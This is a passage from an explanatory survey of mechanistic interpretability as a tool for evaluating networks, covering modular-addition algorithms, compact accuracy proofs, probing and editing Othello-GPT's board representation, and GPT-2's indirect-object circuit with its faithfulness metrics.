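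Accuracy alone could not have separated these networks, but full logits could, because they are all that is needed to compute distance irrelevance. Zhong and colleagues worked out the Pizza formula from the structure of the embeddings, then tested much of it on outputs.

The two algorithms also leave many networks unexplained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy passed Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circular embeddings. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the networks that failed arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left those for later study.

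### Whether it is the same algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. If an answer modulo 91 has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

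With modulus 66 and frequency 11, a cosine repeats exactly every six numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds equally to numbers with the same remainder when divided by six, such as 3, 9 and 15. Modulus 67 is prime, so the cosine has no such exact repeats, but numbers six apart can still get nearly the same response. McCracken and colleagues call these sets of numbers with similar responses approximate cosets. According to them, every network they studied uses neurons of several frequencies to select different approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the network outputs the right answer because it is in all of them.

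They also prove how many frequencies are enough under a simplified model, in which each score is a plain sum of *m* cosines with randomly chosen frequencies. For modulus *n*, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than *δm*, with probability at least *ρ*, if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) ÷ (ln(*π*/*δ*) − 1)

For *n* = 113, *δ* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six random frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. This bound grows only logarithmically with *n*, and the number of frequencies in trained networks grew at about the same rate.

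In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the two kinds of transformer learn different circuits. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to the first MLP layer in hundreds of trained networks. In both kinds, the activations formed the flat disc produced by adding two points on a circle. A Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues showed the same disc. The statistical match between the two kinds was very close but not perfect.

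The earlier measurements still stand alongside these results. Zhong and colleagues looked mainly at logits and gradients, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at the geometry of groups of neurons. Two networks could be similar in one respect and differ in the other. Whether they use "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description is, just as merge sort and insertion sort are the same if the description is only "compare numbers by size". An evaluator can choose the level of detail based on what they need to predict. The abstract account is enough to explain why both networks generalise to new pairs, but an evaluator needs the extra factor in the Pizza formula to predict which pairs will fail first if someone removes some of the circles.

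An apparent difference between algorithms can also come from the analyst's tools. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learned to multiply modulo *p* do so by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every non-zero number is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The networks had seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested an algorithm quite unlike the one for addition, but this was an artefact of using a mathematical transform suited to addition. With a transform based on the exponents, their embeddings contain only a few frequencies, as in networks that learned addition.

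In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) look for shared algorithms without first describing them. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for models A and B, they make variants of each model by changing parts that don't contribute to the task. They then check whether each variant's activations are more similar to A's or to B's, allowing for linear transformations. If A and B share an interpretation, each variant should be equally likely to be closer to either model. The resulting score, congruity, is 1 when half of the variants are closer to the model they were made from and 0 when all of them are.

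They tested the congruity score on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. For each algorithm they built 100 transformers, all at least 96% accurate. The score was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflects how similar different algorithms are. They also used a sentence-completion task for which other researchers had found different circuits in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. The score averaged 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

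An evaluator could use this method to apply a verdict about a small model that researchers have analysed to a larger, unanalysed one. But someone must first know which parts of each model are irrelevant to the task, and finding that out takes much of the work the method is meant to save. Two models that share a shortcut would also have high congruity, so a high score isn't evidence of competence.

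### From an algorithm to a guarantee

Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the purpose of evaluation is prediction. Someone who calls a system fit for use is predicting that it will perform acceptably on future instances of the task. By this standard, a description of a network's algorithm is not yet an evaluation, because someone still has to work out which inputs the algorithm gets right. The Pizza formula, for instance, doesn't include a list of the sums that a given network gets wrong.

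In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose closing this gap by using the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

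The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The number 40 gets about 92% of the attention in the list 40, 38, 12, 7 but only about 53% in 40, 39, 39, 39, so lists with several near-ties are harder. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this can only matter when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one list in 7,000.

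The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every list and count the correct answers. The explanation allows a shorter proof. Since the order of the numbers hardly matters, and attention and copying can be checked separately, Gross and colleagues consider only simplified lists with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network passes the worst-case check on the simplified lists related to a full list, it must also be right on the full list. The computation for this proof grows with the third power of the range of numbers, compared with the fifth power for the direct proof.

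They compared 102 proof strategies. In the table, "unexplained dimensions" measures how much of the network's behaviour a proof treats as unknown.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |

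The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the direct one, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation but guarantee lower accuracy, and a few strategies guarantee only about 0.0003%.

The guarantees weaken because the explanation doesn't account for everything in the network. In the attention scores, one simple pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, and the remainder looks like noise. Noise tends to cancel out in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where it doesn't. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and ten unexplained parts can each change the lead by up to 0.5 points. Together they could remove 5 points, so that input counts as a possible failure in the proof even if the network always gets it right. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors across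 components as a key obstacle to the method, and larger models have many more components.

An advantage of this approach is that a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, so the strength of the bound is a test of the explanation. Ordinary testing is still a better way to estimate average accuracy, because a few thousand random lists would show with very high confidence that these networks are well above 95% accurate. The proofs provide certainty rather than very high confidence, but only for tasks where a correct answer can be defined formally.

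### Checking an explanation step by step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, settle for statistical evidence but ask for more kinds of it. They treat an explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network. The analyst also has to supply two translations, one from activations to the program's symbols and one from symbols back to activations. The explanation must then satisfy four axioms, each on at least a share 1 − *ε* of inputs:

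1. After the first *i* steps, the network's translated activations match the program's state.
2. The program's step *i*, starting from the network's own translated activations, matches what the network does in that step.
3. If the program carries out the first *i* steps and the network finishes the job, the output stays the same.
4. If the program replaces only step *i*, the output stays the same.

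An analyst estimates *ε* for each axiom by counting violations on a test set. The second and fourth axioms test each step separately, while the first and third test steps in sequence, so errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and those inputs never overlap, the whole chain could be wrong on half of all inputs. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' evidence covers only the second and fourth axioms. They tested all four on the modular addition network and report that the trigonometric explanation satisfies them.

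Their new case is 2-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A formula consists of clauses, each containing two variables that may be negated, such as "(*x* or *y*) and (*y* or not *z*)". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. They trained a two-block transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable. By studying attention patterns and fitting decision trees, they concluded that the first block sorts the formula into clauses and the second effectively tests different assignments. They report that this explanation also satisfies the four axioms.

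Five variables allow only 32 assignments, so trying them out is a sound method for every formula in the network's task. The method is impractical for large formulas, since 30 variables allow more than a billion assignments, and there are 2-SAT algorithms that avoid this growth. An evaluator would fail the network if the intended algorithm were one of these, but would have no reason to if the only requirement were correct answers on five-variable formulas.

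## Othello: what a probe for the board state shows

Researchers could write out nearly every step of the modular addition networks because the networks were tiny and the task was simple. With larger networks, the evidence often starts with a probe that finds useful information in the activations. The best-known case is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello.

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The same disc can change many times. If a game opens F4, D3, C6, D6, C5, the disc on D5 starts white, turns black on the third move, white on the fourth and black again on the fifth.

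In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves like this one. It has eight layers, a residual stream 512 numbers wide, and a token for each of the 60 squares where players can move. Nothing in its input indicates that there is a board or that B4 is next to C4. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first copy's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

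A person would make these predictions by keeping track of the board and looking for squares where a new disc would trap opposing discs, which is roughly the intended algorithm. A network might instead rely on surface patterns, such as which moves usually follow which. Li and colleagues ruled out the crudest shortcut, memorising whole games, by training a network without any games that open with C5. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

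Passes provide another behavioural clue. A player who cannot trap any of the opponent's discs has to pass, and the list of moves doesn't record the pass. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the model trained on random games predicts a legal move 98.67% of the time just after a pass. A network that only alternated between the colours would predict moves for the wrong player at that point.

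### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues recorded the residual stream after each layer and trained probes to classify every square as empty, black or white. Their linear probe multiplies the stream's 512 numbers by a matrix of weights to get three scores per square. Their nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, so it can do some computation of its own. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across the layers.

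| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing that a square is empty would be wrong about 47% of the time. Probes beat that even on an untrained network, because its random weights preserve some information about the moves. The linear probe does only about six percentage points better on the trained network than on the untrained one, which is weak evidence that the trained network represents the board. The nonlinear probe does far better, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the probe itself might be computing the board state.

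Comparing with the untrained network is the right way to check whether the nonlinear probe is working out the board itself from traces of the moves. If it could do that, it should have succeeded on the untrained network too, but there it got a quarter of the squares wrong. This isn't decisive, because training might only have stored the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of the doubt by training a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. The new labels raised the linear probe's accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%.

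The labels matter this much because converting between them requires multiplication. Write *m* = 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and *s* = 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour is *m* × *s*, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the model's activations, so it cannot compute this product, but a nonlinear probe can. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was therefore probably doing some computation itself, but only to convert "mine" to "black", not to flip discs.

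The finding also shows that a probe can miss information the network has. An evaluator with only the linear black-and-white probe would have wrongly concluded that the network had no good record of the board, because the probe's labels were poorly chosen. The result is not limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision.

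### What to compare a probe's score with

In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed using a control task to check whether a probe's score reflects what the network encodes or what the probe itself has learned. If the real task is to predict each word's part of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Encoding these tags wouldn't help a language model predict text, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word goes with which tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

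Suppose a linear probe scores 96% on the real tags and 70% on the random ones, while a larger probe scores 97% and 92%. Their selectivities are 26 and 5 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate on the real tags but provides much weaker evidence about the network, because it learns the random tags almost as well as the real ones.

High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe memorised its answers. The probe could still be computing the property from other information, since a probe that did this would also do badly on random labels. In Othello this possibility is more serious than memorisation, because the moves fully determine the board.

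Garg addresses it by asking how well a classifier can do without the network. One such classifier receives only simple facts about each square, such as whether anyone has played there, which player did and how long ago. It never works out any flips, but it still gets 80% of squares right. Garg calls this score the floor and measures how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

(probe accuracy − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

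The linear probe for black and white scores 74%, which is below the floor, so disc placement alone could account for its accuracy. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scores 99% against a floor of 81%, closing 92% of the gap. This is good evidence that the activations contain the results of flips. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white closes only 45% of the gap, but it was trained on fewer positions than Li and colleagues' probe. A probe with their 98.3% accuracy would close about 90%.

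Without comparisons like these, even a statistically significant score can be hard to interpret. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained a small transformer to follow chains of relations between entities and probed it for answers it could not yet give. The probe was right 5.6% of the time, more than twice the 2.5% expected from picking one of 40 answers at random. But a baseline using only the frequency of each answer scored 4.8%, so most of the probe's apparent success required no information about the particular question.

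### From readable to used

None of these comparisons shows that a network uses what a probe can read. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the Othello board state even from a one-layer network, but that only the deeper networks use the board state to predict moves.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar et al. introduced in 2021, tests for use by deleting the property. The researcher trains a linear probe, notes the direction *w* that it reads (scaled to length 1), and removes that direction from the activation *h*:

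*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*

If *h* is (3, 4) and the probe reads along (1, 0), removing that direction leaves (0, 4), and the probe's reading is zero. The researcher repeats this with new probes until none of them does better than guessing, then runs the rest of the network. As a control, the researcher removes the same number of random directions, since any deletion might do some damage.

If the predictions barely change, the network did not need the linearly readable copy of the property, though a nonlinear copy might remain. If they change much more than under the control, the network was using something in the deleted directions, but it could be a different property that tends to occur with the one the researcher had in mind. Elazar et al. found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the deletion changed the predictions.

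Li and colleagues ran a more specific test on Othello-GPT. Instead of deleting the board, they edited one square of it and checked whether the predicted moves became the legal moves for the edited board. They changed the activation *x* in small steps,

*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *L* is the mismatch between the board the probe reads and the board the researchers want, and *α* is the step size. They repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream.

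To score an edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board, say eight, and compared them with the network's top eight predictions. The score is the number of illegal moves among those predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. The baseline is the same score calculated from the network's predictions before the edit.

| Edit | Average errors before | Average errors after |
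|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Every illegal move in the top eight displaces a legal one, so an edit that produces any errors produces at least two. An average of 0.12 errors per edit therefore means that at least 94% of the edits produced none. The unreachable boards are especially informative because the network cannot have seen any sequence of moves that leads to them. The rules of Othello also fix the correct result of each edit in advance, so any edit could have counted against the claim. These results support the conclusion that later layers use the internal board to choose legal moves, and they are much stronger evidence than a probe's score.

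The models may not always use the board state. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes read the board correctly, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The pattern persisted when they required the probes to get only 90% of the board right, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible.

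Late in a game, most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler procedure might be enough to predict them. Yet edits to the network's internal board state still changed its predictions after move 30, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task, or that it computes a rough prediction in early layers and later refines it using the board state.

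The network is also least reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it assigns to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58, even though its top prediction is nearly always legal. They also tried to detect illegal moves from changes in how far the residual stream shifts from one move to the next. A random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator could use this as a hint, but it would produce many false alarms.

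### Many local rules

The edits show how the network uses the board once it has one, but not how it computes the board. A player updates the board one move at a time, and each update depends on the one before. Othello-GPT cannot do this for a whole game, because it has eight layers for up to 60 moves and does not write down intermediate boards. If the intended algorithm is the player's exact procedure, we can tell that the network doesn't use it without examining its activations.

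In 2024, Lin et al. proposed in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that OthelloGPT computes the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. For instance, when someone has just played A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4, one neuron pushes the internal board towards "theirs" on B4, C4 and D4. This guess is reasonable but can be wrong, because the move on A4 might have flipped discs along a diagonal and left the row unchanged. Other parts of the network would then have to correct it. Lin et al. could not rule out a more compact algorithm operating alongside these rules.

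Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such neurons systematically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron would respond. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed those neurons.

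They also tested individual patterns. If a move to H3 is legal because of one diagonal, removing the neurons whose trees mention that diagonal should lower the probability of H3, but it should matter less when a different line makes H3 legal. Across 48 squares away from the centre, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the targeted cases and 8% of the control cases. The difference supports the trees, but the probability did not fall that far in about two thirds of the targeted cases, so other mechanisms must contribute.

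These results are good evidence that the network relies heavily on local rules to choose moves, but more tentative evidence that it relies on them to update the board. The rule-like neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, which mostly identify legal moves, while the earlier layers appear to build the board in a more distributed way. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not take the form of such rules.

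A collection of local rules is not necessarily a shortcut, because if the rules together give the right board in every position, the network is competent in the looser sense. A commenter on the post by Lin et al. argued that such a collection may be close to the best a network with this architecture can do. But separate rules can have gaps that a test on ordinary games may rarely reach.

### One board, many histories

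Vafa et al. (2024) looked for such gaps using only outputs. Their test relies on the fact that two histories leading to the same state must allow the same continuations, while histories leading to different states should differ in at least one valid continuation. For example, the openings F4, D3, C6, D6, C5 and F4, D3, C5, D6, C6 differ only in the order in which black plays C5 and C6, and they produce the same board. A network that tracks the board should therefore accept the same moves after both.

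According to Cao and colleagues, the copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games treats move histories alike when they lead to the same board, but the copy trained on championship games does not. The championship copy predicts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games when someone replaces even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

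Cao and colleagues conclude that a network relying on memorised patterns could still predict legal moves almost perfectly and yield a near-perfect probe. The championship copy is an imperfect example, because 5% of its top predictions were illegal and the best probe got 9% of its squares wrong. It also had a different task, predicting expert play. A network trained for that should give a legal but terrible move a low probability, and the order of the opening moves may reveal something about the players. Neither point explains the invalid games, because experts never play illegal moves.

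Vafa et al. applied the same idea to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. These models almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their outputs included streets that do not exist. Their routes also failed much more often when the researchers forced them to take detours. An ordinary test would have missed these failures because it doesn't include detours.

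A second study by Vafa et al. (2025) fine-tuned trained models on small amounts of data for a new task and examined how they extrapolated. A transformer that predicted planetary orbits well did not learn to predict forces that obey Newton's law of gravitation. Othello models tended to treat two boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs differed. This is compatible with the probe results, which show that the full board is available in the activations. Fine-tuning instead reveals which distinctions a model uses most readily in a new task, and these networks' original training had required the board only for finding legal moves.

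Finding a board representation in Othello-GPT therefore only partly identifies its algorithm. In the copy trained on random games, the activations contain the results of flips and later layers use them, so the network does not rely only on patterns in the move list. It could still compute the flips with a general procedure, hundreds of local rules, or a mixture of the two.

Those possibilities would lead to errors on different boards, but a probe's average accuracy gives little information about where the errors occur. At 99.6% accuracy per square, a board of 64 squares would contain at least one error about 23% of the time if the errors were independent. A general procedure with occasional noise might make errors in all kinds of positions, while local rules would make them mostly in rare patterns, such as a single move that flips discs along several long lines at once. An evaluator who knew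 the rules could set up those positions and check the predictions.

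## Identifying the indirect object: a circuit in GPT-2

The Othello experiments established that later layers use a board held in the activations, but many of the steps that produce it remained unknown. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find the steps GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI trained on ordinary web text, uses for one simple task. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". They claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads are mostly responsible for predicting the indirect object in such sentences.

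A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. To run a circuit alone, they ablate everything outside it and see what the model can still do.

### The task and the proposed steps

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Each prompt names two people and then names one of them again as the giver. On 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the giver's name, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

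Other ways of scoring give lower results, so an accuracy figure for this task means little without the prompts and the scoring rule. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, since other words can also follow "to". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports 92% for the same model when the right name has to be its most likely next word, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%.

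Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

These steps do not mention giving or receiving. They work on every prompt from the templates because the giver is always the repeated name.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

In ordinary activation patching, an early head also gets credit for effects that pass through later ones. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to measure the direct effect of one component (the sender) on another (the receiver):

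1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the three-name prompt and hold every other head at its original output.
3. Record what the receiver would now take in.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and let the later layers recompute.

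If the logit difference drops sharply, the direct path from sender to receiver carries information that the answer depends on. A path counts as direct if it passes through no other attention head, even if it passes through MLPs.

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name mover heads, had the largest positive direct effect on the logits. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary". To check that the heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers computed what each would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the top five resulting tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

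The researchers then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Path patching into the name movers' queries led them to four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject), and patching into those led to heads that detect the repetition of "John". Some of these detectors are induction heads, a known type that helps models continue repeated sequences.

| Type of head | Number | Where it acts | What it does |
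|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | the word after the first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | the second "John" | signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | gives a similar signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | the last word | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | the last word | copies "Mary" to the output |
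| Negative name mover | 2 | the last word | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | the last word | mostly copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads might tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the place where "John" first stood. Wang and colleagues separated the two by inserting these heads' outputs from other prompts. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still John, but it first appears in the other position. Inserting outputs from prompts like this one changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". In "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the position matches the original but the name does not. Outputs from prompts of that kind lowered the difference only to 1.77. All their results roughly fit

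logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each term is 1 if the information is intact and −1 if it is reversed. The network therefore relies more on where the repeated name first stood than on which name it is. The three steps are a fair summary of the result, but the network mostly carries out the second by pointing to a position.

The account covers only how information moves between words. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place and did not work out what they contribute. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task.

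### Heads that take over

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name. One of the negative name movers switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it. The researchers chose eight of the new contributors and called them backup name movers.

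The name movers have the largest direct effect on the answer in the intact model, but someone who judged importance only by removal would conclude that they hardly matter. The redundancy that Heimersheim and Nanda warned about is harder to detect here because the backups mostly stay inactive until the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues suspect, without direct evidence, that dropout caused this redundancy. Dropout disables random parts of a network at each training step, which favors networks that work without any one part.

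### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Here *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit, *F* is the average logit difference, and *C*∖*K* is the circuit without the set of heads *K*.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform like the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. It was 0.46, and the model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

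**Completeness** requires the circuit *C* and the full model *M* to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| should be small. Suppose a model contains two circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. An explanation that includes only one is perfectly faithful, but when researchers remove that circuit from the model, the other still produces the answer, which shows that the explanation was incomplete.

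**Minimality** requires every head to contribute to the circuit's performance. For each head *v*, there should be some set *K* of other heads such that, once *K* is removed, also removing *v* noticeably changes performance. The other heads have to be removed first because a backup head's contribution can't be detected while the main heads work.

The circuit did well on minimality, since every head could change the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though 1% is a low threshold. Completeness was harder to establish because there are too many sets of heads to test them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads produced only small gaps. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit predicts the effects of some damage to the model very badly.

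Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder circuit with half as many heads, leaving out the backups, the negative name movers and some others. It was less complete than their main circuit but scored better on faithfulness, with a gap from the full model of only 0.1 compared with 0.46.

### How the ablation changes the score

All these numbers depend on what replaces the ablated activations. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they used averages, which preserve whatever the prompts have in common. They averaged over the three-name prompts because the original prompts always repeat a name, and averaging over those would have preserved the information that the circuit is supposed to compute. They averaged separately for each template to keep the grammar the same. A third option is resample ablation, which inserts the activation from a single different prompt.

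*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six such choices. A researcher has to choose the replacement value, how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, which word positions to include, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies compared in the paper made the same six choices.

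One way to test whether a circuit is enough to produce the answer is to run the original prompt and corrupt every connection outside the circuit, so that information about the original names can flow only through the circuit. Another is to run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's original activations. The second test is more lenient because heads outside the circuit can read the restored activations and help produce the answer.

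Wang and colleagues' circuit raises a similar problem. They defined it as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, so the heads they kept could also pass information through connections outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for this circuit and two others were highly sensitive to such choices about how to ablate. They conclude that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

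The replacement prompt partly determines the task being tested. Mueller and colleagues note that if the prompt contains a random name in place of one of the originals, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name. An evaluator therefore can't compare one circuit's 87% with another's 95% unless the researchers used the same procedure for both.

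### Stricter tests and a benchmark

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced scores with statistical tests that a circuit passes or fails:

- **Equivalence:** on random prompts, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
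- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

Two circuits that programmers wrote into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers found in trained models, one for repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only the minimality test. The other two, the indirect-object circuit and one for comparing years, failed all three.

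The equivalence test is very strict because it counts only whether the circuit or the model does better on each prompt, ignoring the size of the difference. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 lower than the model's on every prompt would fail, although few evaluators would care about so small a gap. Failing minimality is more informative, and it doesn't contradict the earlier result. Wang and colleagues showed that every head matters once certain other heads are removed, while Shi and colleagues showed that some connections make no clear difference when the rest of the circuit is intact. Shi and colleagues also found that the discovered circuits were far from random parts of the model, so the circuits can still be useful approximations even though the failures count against treating them as exact.

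Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, and researchers have since automated the search. Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare the automatic methods on fixed prompts and replacement prompts. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit as

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) ÷ (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

where *m* is a logit difference and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. If the empty model scores 0.5, the full model 3.5 and the circuit 2.9, then *f* is 2.4 ÷ 3 = 0.8.

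A method can usually raise *f* by including more of the network, so MIB measures *f* at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and summarises the curve in two ways. The first is the area under the curve, which is larger for circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between the curve and *f* = 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the model. Leaving out heads like the negative name movers might raise *f* to 1.2, which improves the first measure but makes the second worse. An evaluator who wants to know how the model works, including what makes it fail, needs the second measure.

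Attribution methods and mask optimisation did best. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once, instead of running each one. Mask optimisation trains a switch for every component, aiming to turn off as many as possible while keeping the behaviour. MIB has a separate track for locating particular variables inside activations, where sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

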